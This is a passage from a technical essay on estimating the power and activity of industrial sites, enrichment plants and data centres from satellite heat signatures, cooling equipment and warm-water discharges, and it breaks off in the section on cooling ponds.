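The ground and clouds also emit in the two mid-wave bands, at 3.7 and 4.05 µm, so a simple threshold doesn't work there. Ordinary pixels form a narrow diagonal when one band is plotted against the other, and a pixel containing a small hot source lies off it.

The algorithm then fits a Planck curve to the measured radiances L:

L(λ) = ε × B(λ, T)

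Here ε is the fraction of the pixel that the source fills. It is the same in every band, so the ratio of two bands depends only on temperature. A source that is 4.4 times as bright at 1.61 µm as at 4.05 µm has a temperature of 1,800 K, and one that is 0.45 times as bright has a temperature of 1,000 K. The absolute brightness then gives ε. In practice, a numerical search adjusts T and ε together until the curve fits all the usable bands, with a second curve for the ground if the mid-wave bands are among them. Two multiplications give the remaining results:

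source area = ε × pixel area

radiant heat = σT⁴ × source area

The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴.

Temperature estimates are fairly stable. Thirty observations of an Iraqi flare in January 2013 averaged 1,720 K with a standard deviation of 61 K. Area estimates are less certain, but their errors partly cancel those in temperature when the two are used to calculate radiant heat. *Extending Nighttime Combustion Source Detection Limits with Short Wavelength VIIRS Data* (Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues, 2019) describes a fire so bright that it overloaded two bands. Leaving those bands out of the fit lowered the estimated temperature from 1,151 K to 988 K and raised the estimated area from 2,347 to 5,338 square metres, but radiant heat rose only from 234 to 288 MW.

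In a test on the Luxor hotel's light beam in Las Vegas, Nightfire's temperature estimate was right, but its results implied far too much heat. The beam comes from 39 xenon lamps of 7,000 watts each, pointing straight up. Nightfire estimated a temperature of 6,000 K, which matches the lamps' rating, and an area of 0.2 square metres. Together these imply about 15 MW of radiant heat, but the lamps use only 0.27 MW. The formula assumes that a source radiates equally in every direction, which isn't true of lamps with reflectors. Furnaces have walls instead of reflectors, so the formula is more likely to underestimate their heat.

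### The smallest detectable hot source

The 2013 paper lists the smallest area that the 1.6 µm band can detect at each temperature. Multiplying by σT⁴ converts these areas to megawatts. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 1% of a plant's power leaves as radiation from exposed surfaces at the stated temperature.

| Source temperature | Smallest area | Radiant heat | Plant's total power |
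| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 K | 104,031 m² | 369 MW | 37,000 MW |
| 700 K | 632 m² | 8.6 MW | 860 MW |
| 1,000 K | 13.7 m² | 0.78 MW | 78 MW |
| 1,400 K | 1.07 m² | 0.23 MW | 23 MW |
| 1,800 K | 0.26 m² | 0.15 MW | 15 MW |

The limits for cooler sources have improved since then. In January 2018 the first VIIRS instrument began recording a second short-wave band (2.25 µm) at night. The 2019 paper gives the smallest detectable area for a source at 700 K as 53 square metres, or 0.72 MW, a twelfth of the earlier figure. The limit for flares at 1,800 K did not change.

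The night-lights band is far more sensitive to flames. By the same paper's estimate, it can detect a flame of 0.001 square metres at 1,800 K, radiating about 600 watts. In a part of central India with a lot of crop burning, it detected 15 times as many fire pixels as Nightfire in 2015. But a single band cannot measure temperature or distinguish a flame from a lamp, so this sensitivity is useful only away from electric lighting.

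### Finding furnaces among fires

Most of Nightfire's detections are burning vegetation. In *Global Satellite Monitoring of Exothermic Industrial Activity via Infrared Emissions*, Elvidge, Zhizhin and colleagues (2023) separated industrial sites from these fires by looking for persistent heat. They divided the world into cells about 460 m across and counted how often each cell was hot on cloudless nights from 2012 to 2022. They kept cells that were hot at least 2% of the time, or at least 1% if their average temperature was above 1,300 K. After further checks, about 20,000 sites in 143 countries remained.

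Three-quarters of the sites in the catalogue are gas flares, and another 1,732 are metal plants, mostly steelworks. The researchers labelled sites by matching them to existing directories of steelworks, coal plants, cement works and landfills. An undeclared furnace would not be in any directory, so it would probably be among the 1,872 sites listed as unknown or as industry of undetermined type. That is few enough for an analyst to check each one in daytime images.

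This makes hot sources much easier to search for than warm roofs. *VIIRS Nightfire Super-Resolution Method for Multiyear Cataloging of Natural Gas Flaring Sites* (Zhizhin, Elvidge and colleagues, 2026) locates individual flare stacks to within about 50 m, although the pixels are at least 15 times as wide. Pixels fall in slightly different places each night, so years of detections form a cloud centred on the source. The paper's 2025 preprint also describes quarterly updates. The update for April to July 2025 included 1,625 new hot sources, of which 545 had average temperatures above 1,300 K.

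Persistence filters miss some furnaces. If a plant exposes molten metal for 15 minutes a day at random times, it is hot in only about 1% of satellite passes, which is half the threshold for sources below 1,300 K. Combining fire detections with night lights might identify some of these plants. AIRCAS's *New Dataset Offers Insight to Global Industrial Heat Sources* describes a Chinese catalogue of 25,544 sites that uses this method.

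Once a site is in the catalogue, its nightly record can show when it starts, stops or changes. *VIIRS Nightfire (VNF)* (Elvidge, 2025) uses the steel mill at Granite City, Illinois, as an example. National totals need more careful interpretation. The number of active sites in China rose steeply from December 2017, but the 2023 paper attributes this to the new 2.25 µm band. India's total falls every monsoon because of cloud, and Russia's falls from May to July because northern nights are too bright.

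### From radiant heat to gas burned

Flaring is the best-tested use of these data. To convert radiant heat into a volume of gas, analysts need to know how much radiation a given flow produces. *Ground-truth Validation of VIIRS Nightfire for Gas Flaring Estimates* (Zhizhin, Elvidge and Kodesh) describes 24 test flares in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in early 2018, each lit as the satellite passed over. *An Improved Calibration for Satellite Estimation of Flared Gas Volumes* (Zhizhin, Elvidge and colleagues, 2025) derives a new conversion from test flares at low, medium and high flows. Earlier World Bank reports used a conversion fitted to national flaring figures, so their satellite estimates were less independent of official data. The estimates for 2025 use the test flares instead, along with three satellites and the new catalogue, according to *Enhancing satellite flare data for action* (Zhizhin and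 Elvidge).

The World Bank's *2026 Global Gas Flaring Tracker Report* (2026) puts flaring in 2025 at 167 billion cubic metres, or about 190 GW of heat at 36 megajoules per cubic metre. EnergyNow reports that the volume was 6% more than the revised figure for 2024, and Anyaogu (2026), writing for Reuters, attributes the rise to Russia and Iran.

The 2025 preprint cites errors of −8% to +29% for national totals. A 6% rise can still be real if the errors are similar each year.

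If a fifth of a flare's heat leaves as radiation, the 0.15 MW limit corresponds to about 0.8 MW of burning gas, or roughly 1,800 cubic metres a day. Seymour, Xie and Kang (2025), in *Global gas flaring volumes may be underestimated*, compared satellite estimates with more than a decade of company reports in Canada. They point out that VIIRS misses small flares that it should in theory detect. Possible reasons include cloud, data filtering and operators who flare only by day.

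Flares that burn only occasionally are a large part of the problem. The new catalogue contains about twice as many active flares as the annual ones. For the United States in 2024, it lists 8,402, compared with 3,545 in the annual catalogue. Satellites detected the typical flare in the new catalogue on only 5% of the passes that could have shown it. The new catalogue also includes all 46 terminals that liquefy gas for export, but these are large sites at known locations, so their inclusion is little evidence of how well it covers small flares.

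### Steel, cement and refining

A steelworks' hotspots should follow its output more closely than a refinery's flares do, because steelmakers use heat to make their product, while refineries use flares to dispose of waste. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions from satellite and other data, relies on this link for its steel estimates. Its member TransitionZero uses Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images to find hotspots at plants with blast furnaces. The intensity of the hotspots gives an estimate of each plant's production, according to Enlit World, which puts the number of plants at 345. TransitionZero says the first estimates covered 65% of the world's operating blast-furnace capacity.

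These figures are not a fully independent check on what companies report. Climate TRACE trained and cross-checked its steel estimates on a plant database from Global Energy Monitor, an organisation that tracks energy and heavy industry. A method that starts from a list of plants only monitors those plants, so it cannot find a steelworks missing from the list.

*Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* offers a more direct test. It compares hotspots in 20 m images with the annual output of ArcelorMittal's works in Asturias, Spain, from 2016 to 2024. Hotspots explained between 70% and nearly 100% of the variation, depending on whether the comparison was for a single unit, a plant or the country. With only nine annual figures, however, a measured 70% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 15% to 93%. In a harder test, the Spanish calibration was applied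 to France and Germany, and the estimates of national production for 2024 came within 15%. Errors for individual plants are probably larger, since some of them cancel in a national total.

It is easier to tell whether a furnace is running than how much it makes. Climate TRACE gives the example of the Gary Works in Indiana, where short-wave infrared images showed heat from four blast furnaces at the start of 2020, before the pandemic disrupted production. *From Heat to Carbon*, by the satellite company SatVu, includes thermal images of Dunkirk, France, that distinguish a working blast furnace from two idle ones. Because this example comes from the company's own showcase, it isn't evidence of how often the method fails.

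Cement works are much harder to detect. The 2023 catalogue contains only 83, though the world has thousands. The flame in a cement kiln is hotter than molten steel, but it burns inside a rotating steel tube lined with brick. Suppose the tube is 60 m long and 4 m wide, and its outer surface is at 600 K. Seen from above, it covers 240 square metres, but a surface at that temperature must cover 5,298 square metres to be detected in the 1.6 µm band, which the catalogue relies on.

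Satellites usually detect refineries by their flares, because the furnaces that heat the crude oil are enclosed. The catalogue lists 1,535 flares at refineries and other processing sites. A refinery flares gas it cannot use, often when something has gone wrong, so a bright flare may mean that output has fallen. Flares are therefore a poor measure of how much a refinery produces, though they are good evidence that it exists.

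### Industries without exposed hot surfaces

Any process that its owner can enclose presents the same problem as the kiln. Insulation saves fuel, so a well-run plant tends to be harder to detect even if nobody is trying to hide it. A roof over a furnace also makes it harder to detect, because the satellite then measures the temperature of the roof.

Electrification also removes flames and exhaust from the site. TransitionZero's method does not cover electric arc furnaces, which melt steel with an electric current. Trellis reports that Climate TRACE uses electricity grid data to estimate emissions from these furnaces and from aluminium plants. The molten salt in an aluminium smelter is at about 1,230 K, and 3 square metres of it would be detectable in the open, but it lies beneath a crust, covers and a roof. Most of the 570 MW of heat that the Tomago smelter releases therefore leaves at temperatures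 too low for Nightfire to detect.

Machining, assembly and computing have no large hot surfaces. At 1.6 µm, a roof at 40 °C is about 8,000 times too faint for VIIRS to detect, even if it fills the entire pixel. The mid-wave test doesn't help, because a uniformly warm roof lies on the same diagonal as warm ground. A data centre could therefore grow from 10 MW to 10 GW without its waste heat producing a Nightfire detection. An analyst would have to look for it in the long-wave infrared, where roofs and cooling equipment a few degrees warmer than the air emit measurably more radiation.

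## Warm roofs and cooling equipment

A quarter of a century ago, arms-control researchers were looking for the warm roofs of uranium enrichment plants in satellite images. These plants raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One early method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The pumps turn a huge amount of electricity into heat, inside some of the largest roofed buildings in the world. If thermal images could not show that a diffusion plant was running, they would be unlikely to work for a smaller facility.

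### The heat balance of a roof

Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, studied the Portsmouth diffusion plant in Ohio. Heat from the machinery passes through the roof by conduction, then leaves the top by warming the air and by radiation. Once temperatures are steady, the flow through the roof equals the flow away from it:

(k/d)(T_in − T_roof) = h(T_roof − T_air) + 0.9σ(T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

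Each term is in watts per square metre. The roof's conductivity k is 0.5 watts per metre per kelvin, its thickness d is 0.1 m, and h, the heat lost to still air, is 10 watts per square metre per kelvin. σ is the constant in Nightfire's formula for radiant heat. The factor 0.9 is the roof's emissivity, or how much it radiates compared with an ideal emitter at the same temperature. Temperatures in the radiation term must be in kelvin.

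Suppose the air under the ceiling is at 60 °C and the air outside is at 4 °C. A roof at 18 °C gains 5 × 42 = 210 watts per square metre by conduction from below. It loses 10 × 14 = 140 to the outside air and about 65 by radiation, a total of 205. The gain and loss balance almost exactly at 18.2 °C, about 14 °C warmer than the outside air. On a 35 °C summer day, the same calculation puts the roof at 41 °C, only 6 °C warmer than the outside air. Landsat images can distinguish temperatures a few degrees apart, so Bernstein expected the plant's heat to show all year.

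### Two images of Portsmouth

The images came from Landsat 5, whose thermal pixels were 120 m across, so each of the plant's three process buildings filled only eight or nine pixels. Bernstein analysed one image from February 1991, when Portsmouth was making highly enriched uranium, and one from March 1994, when it was making reactor fuel. By 1994 the operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages in building 326, which had done the final enrichment.

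| Building | Roof above surroundings, 1991 | Roof above surroundings, 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 (mostly shut down by 1994) | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

All three buildings stand out clearly in both images, but their warmth does not match their level of activity. The temperature difference between Building 326 and its surroundings was 6.6 °C larger in 1994, after most of the building had stopped operating, than in 1991. This is probably because there was a breeze in 1991 and the air was calm in 1994. Bernstein estimates that a steady wind of 6.7 metres per second cools a roof by about 15 °C.

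Comparing neighbouring roofs removes some of the effect of the weather. Building 326 was 0.6 °C cooler than building 333 in 1991 and 4.0 °C cooler in 1994. The change is in the expected direction and is about three times its random error. However, pixels at the edge of a building mix the roof with colder ground, and the image supplier had smoothed the data. Together these effects can lower a roof's measured temperature by 2 °C. A 5% change in emissivity can shift it by another 2 to 3 °C. These errors would cancel if they were the same for both buildings or in both years, but nobody had measured the roofs to find out. Bernstein concluded that thermal images might reveal the shutdown of a single building, but that these two images did not prove it.

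Sunlight is a more serious problem. If the roof absorbs a quarter of the morning sun, its predicted temperature in 1994 rises from 18 to 23 °C, close to the measured values of 22 to 26 °C. Bernstein calls this agreement fortuitous, because the true absorption is unknown. A dark roof could absorb 80% of the same sunlight, or about 260 watts per square metre. If it lost 15 watts per square metre for each kelvin above the air temperature, it would be almost 18 °C warmer than the air with every machine switched off, which is as warm as building 326 was. Images taken at night would avoid most of this solar heating.

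Usable images were also scarce. Bernstein found about 200 images in the archive for 1988 to 1998, but only 50, or about five a year, remained after he rejected those that were cloudy, damaged or impossible to preview. Landsat 7, then new, could take up to 22 daytime images a year and perhaps as many again at night. Five to ten clear images a year would probably be enough to detect the restart of part of a diffusion plant, because restarting takes several months.

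Bernstein concluded that thermal images can very likely show that a large diffusion plant is running, in clear weather and for most of the year, but are not robust enough to verify a treaty on their own. They could prompt an inspection, help inspectors prepare for a visit or reduce the number of visits needed. An operator could make the images misleading by adding insulation, changing the roof's surface, putting unrelated heat sources in the building or moving heat to another part of the site.

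### How little of the heat reaches the roof

Portsmouth's three roofs cover about 37 hectares. At 210 watts per square metre, they pass about 79 MW of heat.

The plant used far more power than that. Diffusion takes about 2,400 kWh per separative work unit (SWU), the industry's measure of how much enrichment a plant does. If Portsmouth produced 7 million SWU a year, roughly its full capacity, it drew about 1,900 MW, and only 4% of its heat went through the roofs. Even at a third of that output, the share would be 12%. Fans blew much of the rest out through roof vents, and water carried heat from each building to a cooling tower, where most of that heat left in water vapour.

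The same heat balance gives the smallest detectable heat output. Near 10 °C, a roof loses about 10 watts per square metre per kelvin to still air and about 5 by radiation. Warming a pixel 100 m across by 1 K therefore takes 15 × 10,000 watts, or 150 kW, through the surface. In the first section's example, the detection threshold for a single image was 3.9 K. The table converts both temperature rises to the power of the whole plant.

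| Share of the plant's heat that passes through the surface | Plant that warms the pixel by 1 K | Plant that reaches the 3.9 K threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 0.15 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 10% | 1.5 MW | 6 MW |
| 4%, as at Portsmouth | 3.8 MW | 15 MW |

These figures assume still air and a plant that fits in one pixel. Wind would raise them.

They also assume that the share of power escaping through the roof stays fixed as a plant grows, which is often wrong. The heat passing through a roof depends on the insulation and the indoor temperature, so using more power increases it only if the building gets hotter. Consider a 100 MW data centre with a 10-hectare roof that passes 0.3 watts per square metre per kelvin, which is typical of good modern insulation. If the air is at 30 °C inside and 20 °C outside, 3 watts per square metre pass through the roof and warm it by 0.2 K. That adds up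 to 0.3 MW, or 0.3% of the data centre's power. The operator could double the number of servers and add enough cooling to keep the air at 30 °C without warming the roof any further. If the outside air were at 40 °C, heat would flow inwards.

A roof's temperature therefore sets no upper limit on the size of the plant under it. Measuring it is useful for old, hot, thinly insulated buildings like those at Portsmouth, but nearly useless for a modern building with good cooling.

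### Centrifuge plants

Most modern enrichment plants spin the gas in centrifuges instead of pumping it through barriers. Bernstein estimates that a centrifuge plant has about a tenth of the energy use and a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant with the same output, so the heat per square metre of building may not be very different. But the centrifuge building covers no more than one pixel in a Landsat 5 image, or about four in a Landsat 7 image. Bernstein took ten pixels as a rough minimum. By that standard, even China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou, about 700 m by 100 m, was barely visible to Landsat 5.

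North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon is a harder case. In 2010 its officials told visiting American scientists that it had a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. At 240 kWh per SWU, a tenth of the figure for diffusion, the plant would use an average of 0.22 MW, slightly less than an American supermarket. If all of that power escaped as heat through the roof within one 100 m pixel, the pixel would warm by 1.5 K, well below the 3.9 K threshold. A series of warm readings would also be weak evidence of enrichment, because ordinary space heating could easily give off as much heat as the centrifuges.

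### Thermal images with finer pixels

Smaller pixels solve part of this problem. SatVu's HotSat satellites record thermal infrared in pixels 3.5 m across, and about 1,200 of these would fit into one Landsat 5 thermal pixel. Ten HotSat pixels cover about 120 square metres, roughly the floor area of a family house, so almost any industrial building meets Bernstein's ten-pixel minimum.

The finer pixels are most useful for cooling equipment. Air-cooled condensers at data centres blow out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than the air around them, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). If the equipment's metal surfaces are 8 °C warmer than their surroundings and cover 500 square metres, they raise the average temperature of a 100 m pixel by only 0.4 °C, which is lost in the background, but a 3.5 m pixel that falls entirely on the equipment shows the full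 8 °C. An analyst can then look directly at the place where most of the heat leaves, so the roof's insulation no longer matters.

SatVu (2025) published such an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is a data centre whose computers compete to add entries to the currency's ledger, usually at full power around the clock. In the image, rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct temperatures. According to SatVu, these show which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. The company did not name the mine's owner. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, notes that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which consumes 700 MW.

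The image is good evidence that a satellite can distinguish a working section of a very large site from an idle one. SatVu's announcement gives no temperatures or estimate in megawatts, so the image is not a measurement of power. It is also a single image of a site nearly 3,000 times as powerful as a supermarket, so it gives little indication of the smallest site a satellite could detect.

Space.com reports that the image was most likely taken in 2023, because SatVu's only satellite failed in December of that year, although SatVu described the activity as near-real-time. HotSat-2 replaced that satellite on 30 March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Regular monitoring of known sites at this resolution is therefore only just becoming possible.

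### Counting fans

Cooling equipment also appears in ordinary daylight images, which have much finer pixels than thermal ones. Epoch AI bases its power estimates on images with pixels of about 30 cm, fine enough for an analyst to count the fans on each cooling unit.

The first step is to identify the type of equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower has a few fans several metres wide. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of products and fitted curves that predict a unit's cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the area of the unit. Two formulas then give the power:

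computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak PUE

"Computing power" here means the electrical power of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information.

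One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which comes to 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons per minute. Cooling capacity should lie between computing power and total power, and total power is assumed to be 1.2 times computing power (a PUE of 1.2), so the computing equipment would draw at most 175 to 210 MW and the whole building 210 to 250 MW.

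That agreement is impressive, but the permit lists the towers' capacity, not how much of it was in use. Operators install enough cooling for the hottest day of the year and often add spare units. A fan looks much the same in a photograph whether it is turning at full speed, slowly or not at all.

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be twice or half the predicted value, depending on how the operator runs it. Errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had other estimates to compare with, such as those based on the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit them, so errors at new sites could well be larger. Epoch AI's general error factor of 1.4 is more realistic. It means that a site estimated at 100 MW has an 80% chance of being between 71 and 140 MW.

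Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI at first took the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Someone who did not know roughly how much power a building that size can use might have accepted the figure.

Some sites, such as Amazon's standard data centres, have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so there are no fans to count. Epoch AI's model does not cover these data centres, although one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as computers pack more power into each square metre.

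Air-cooled equipment needs large openings even if it is hidden. Removing 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 10 tonnes of air per second, or 8,300 cubic metres. If the air moves at 5 metres per second, it needs about 1,700 square metres of openings to leave and a similar area to enter. Louvres in the walls could provide that area without being visible from directly above, though they would show in images taken at an angle. A site cooled by a river would need almost no openings for cooling air.

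### What visible images add at known sites

Two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute with a long history in arms control, illustrate how much analysts can learn from such images. Their author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the studies are not an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

The company Khazna is building a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, with a footprint of 10 hectares, the same as the insulated building in the earlier example. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement confirms it. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Workers were still covering the foundations in late May and June, and the steel frame was only nearing completion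 in August. Khazna had first promised to start operating the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase.

So satellite images can correct an owner's claims about construction, which is useful when the owner has a reason to exaggerate. The owners of a hidden industry would instead have a reason to understate or hide construction. In May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, an image of the Ajman site showed two fenced yards with vehicles and building materials. In hindsight these were the start of a data centre, but at the time they could have been part of almost any construction project.

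The other case is xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Estimates from the cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 MW, a wide range that includes the 300 MW the local utility had agreed to supply. Substations gave a better estimate. The utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one new substation, and images showed a third of about the same size next door, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. This agrees with the figure the utility had announced in May 2025, but the test was not blind because that figure was already public. The inference also depended on the neighboring substation's published capacity.

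The author considers visible images poorly suited to monitoring a completed site, because little changes outside apart from the vehicles. They are also poorly suited to searching for sites, because industrial buildings look alike and a smaller data centre may occupy part of an existing commercial building. Thermal images could help with monitoring, since a chiller is warm only when it is running. They would help less with searching, because a food-processing plant has warm chillers too.

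### Do data centres warm the land for miles around?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), which received wide press coverage that year, estimated that land temperatures rise by 2 °C on average when a data centre starts operating, and that the warming extends up to 10 km. If this were correct, an analyst could easily search for undeclared data centres in free satellite images with pixels hundreds of metres wide.

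They used land temperatures from MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites, for 2004 to 2024 on a 500 m grid. From a database of more than 11,000 data centres they chose 8,472 outside dense urban areas, and they had usable results for 6,733. After removing the seasons and outliers, they compared each month's temperature at a site with the average of the months before:

Δ = T(this month) − average of T over the previous k months

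With k = 60, the average rise was 2.07 °C, and individual rises ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Other values of k, from one year to ten, gave almost the same average. The warming was 1 °C 4.5 km away and fell to 30% of its peak within 7 km.

The study compares each place only with its own past. It has no control sites, such as places where a developer built a warehouse in the same year, so it cannot show how much of the warming comes from the servers and how much from covering a field with a building. The paper assumes that waste heat is the cause, and most of the remedies it suggests are ways to use less power.

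The range of results is also suspicious. The smallest change was a rise of 0.3 °C. Weather alone changes a place's average temperature from month to month, so among thousands of sites, some should have been cooler than their previous average when the data centre opened. Even with a true average rise of 2 °C, real monthly temperatures would be very unlikely to show a rise at every site unless the processing had removed much of the variation.

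The roof balance gives an estimate of the power that such warming would need. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 square kilometres. If it loses 15 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, keeping all of it at least 1 °C warmer takes at least about 950 MW of continuous power. If the warming is assumed to fall in straight lines from 2.07 °C at the centre, through the values at 4.5 and 7 km, to zero at 10 km, the total is about 3,000 MW. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026) reports that most of the data centres in the sample are much smaller, around 10 to 20 MW. Even the lower figure is about 50 to 100 times what they could supply, and that comparison assumes that all their heat goes into the ground, when most of it rises and blows away.

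The writer Andy Masley made a similar calculation soon after the paper appeared. He spread the heat of a 100 MW data centre over a circle 1.6 km in radius, which gives 12.5 watts per square metre, and found this too little to explain the warming of about 1.5 °C that the paper reports at that distance. He estimated that 2 to 5% of the heat would reach the ground, enough for a few hundredths of a degree of warming.

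His alternative explanation is land use. On a sunny day, roofs and paving can be 20 °C warmer than grass. If they cover 2.5 hectares of a 500 m pixel, a tenth of its area, that difference raises the pixel's average temperature by 2 °C, whatever the building contains. The wider warming could come from the roads, warehouses and housing that tend to spread in the same districts. Judge, who writes for the Uptime Institute, a company that serves data-centre operators, also thinks roofs and car parks are enough to explain the result.

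Land use does not explain why the measured temperature jumps in the month when a data centre opens, since roofs and car parks take shape over the months before. Masley admits that he cannot explain this. The dates in the database may be unreliable, and some may mark the end of construction rather than the opening. Waste heat does not explain the jump either, because operators usually install and switch on servers over months or years, which should cause gradual warming.

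A later study by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation and colleagues added the missing comparison with control sites, using 13 years of thermal images of 12 data centres near Tokyo. The journal's publisher summarised the results in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026). By day, the land became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler when a data centre opened, because the roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the change was negligible directly over the buildings and under 0.3 °C across clusters several kilometres wide. In drier and continental climates, the night warming began during construction, before any servers were installed.

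These findings count against Marinoni's explanation, but they also complicate Masley's. New roofs can warm or cool a site by day, depending on their colour and on what was there before. Twelve sites around one city cannot show what happens at thousands of others. Jing's team reached a similar conclusion from the energy argument, which does not depend on the sample. They calculated that warming on the scale claimed would take 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release.

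The Tokyo result also suggests how large a cluster of data centres could be without showing up in this way. Warming a circle 3 km in radius by 0.3 °C takes about 130 MW of heat through the ground. If a twentieth of their waste heat reached the ground, the data centres in that circle would together have to draw 2,500 MW to cause that warming.

### Warm air downwind

Data centres warm the air close to them. Arizona State University researchers led by David Sailor measured this around four sites in the Phoenix area, ranging from a single 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with fast-response thermometers upwind and downwind of each site at the same time. The downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average, and 2.2 °C warmer at most. They detected the difference up to about 500 m from the edge of a site.

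The amount of heat is plausible. Suppose a 100 MW site releases its heat into a stream of air 300 m wide that moves at 3 metres per second. If the heat mixes evenly to a height of about 115 m, the stream warms by 0.8 °C. The warming soon fades as the plume rises, spreads and takes in more air. Some of the measured difference probably comes from hot roofs and paving, because a warehouse of the same size would also warm the air blowing across it. Measurements before and after a site opened, or around a similar warehouse, would help separate the site's waste heat from this effect.

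CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reports that researchers think residents of Slough are probably feeling heat from the town's large cluster of data centres. The Phoenix results make that plausible for people living within a few hundred metres of the cooling equipment. They do not support a rise of 1 °C at 4.5 km, about nine times the greatest distance at which the Phoenix team could detect warming.

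The same measurements could be a cheap way to check a suspected site from outside its fence. Two cars and a portable weather station were enough to detect the heat of data centres as small as 36 MW. An inspector would need to know which building to drive around, and would need a steady wind and no other large heat source nearby. A site that sent its heat into a river would barely warm the air.

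## Heat released into water and as vapour

A cubic metre of water absorbs 4.18 megajoules (MJ) of heat for each 1 °C it warms, about 3,500 times as much as the same volume of air. A plant on a river or coast can therefore release hundreds of megawatts through a single outlet, without the banks of fans that air cooling needs. But warm water tends to float, so much of the heat ends up at the surface, where a thermal sensor can measure it.

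### What each cooling system shows

Once-through cooling, the simplest system, pumps water from a river, lake or sea past the hot equipment and returns it warmer. A flow of 50 cubic metres per second that returns 10 °C warmer carries away about 2,000 MW of heat, which is what a 1,000 MW power station rejects if it turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity. Rodgers reports in *Remote Sensing of Power Station Thermal Discharges* that Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board began observing such discharges with airborne thermal infrared sensors in the mid-1960s. A plant with a cooling pond works the same way but reuses the water after it cools in the open.

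A wet cooling tower needs much less water than a once-through system because it evaporates some of the water into a stream of air. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 MJ, while warming it by 10 °C absorbs only 0.042 MJ (Zhang 2000, *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*). To remove 100 MW of heat, a wet tower evaporates about 42 litres per second, whereas a once-through system pumps about 2,400. A dry tower passes the hot water through finned tubes and evaporates none of it, but Zhang's figures imply that it needs almost four times as much air as a wet tower.

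| Cooling system | In thermal images | In visible images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once-through | Warm plume spreading from the outlet | Pumphouses, foam, disturbed waves, gaps in winter ice |
| Cooling pond | Warm pond, hottest near the outlet | The pond itself, often several square kilometres |
| Wet tower | Warm tower top and white plume | Tower and white plume |
| Dry tower | Warm tubes and metal | Large tower or rows of fans, no plume |

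Thermal sensors can detect a white plume because its water droplets radiate at all thermal wavelengths. Water vapour radiates mostly at wavelengths that the air above absorbs, so the plume disappears from thermal images once the droplets evaporate, even if the air in it is still warm.

### Warming a river

If a discharge mixes completely with the water it enters, the warming is:

temperature rise = power / (density × heat capacity × flow)

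Warming a cubic metre of fresh water by 1 K takes 4.18 MJ. A site that rejects 1 GW of heat into a large river carrying 1,000 m³/s, a little under half the flow of the lower Rhine, therefore warms it by 0.24 K. A site that rejects only 100 MW of heat into a river carrying 50 m³/s warms it by 0.48 K.

| River flow | Warming from 100 MW | Heat that warms the river by 1 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m³/s | 2.4 K | 42 MW |
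| 50 m³/s | 0.48 K | 209 MW |
| 1,000 m³/s | 0.024 K | 4,180 MW |

A 1 K difference between the water upstream and downstream in one image is a reasonable threshold, because most atmospheric errors cancel. Neither site would reach it. The smallest river warms most, but it may be only 20 m wide, a fifth of a Landsat thermal pixel, so most of the signal would come from the banks. A sensor with pixels of a few metres would avoid that problem.

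Complete mixing can take kilometres, and until then the plume is much warmer than the average. If the 100 MW site heats its cooling water by 10 °C, it discharges 2.4 m³/s, which forms a narrow warm stream along the bank. An analyst who knows the outlet's location should therefore look there first.

### Warming a pond

A pond warms until its surface loses heat as fast as the plant supplies it:

temperature rise = power / (surface area × heat-exchange coefficient)

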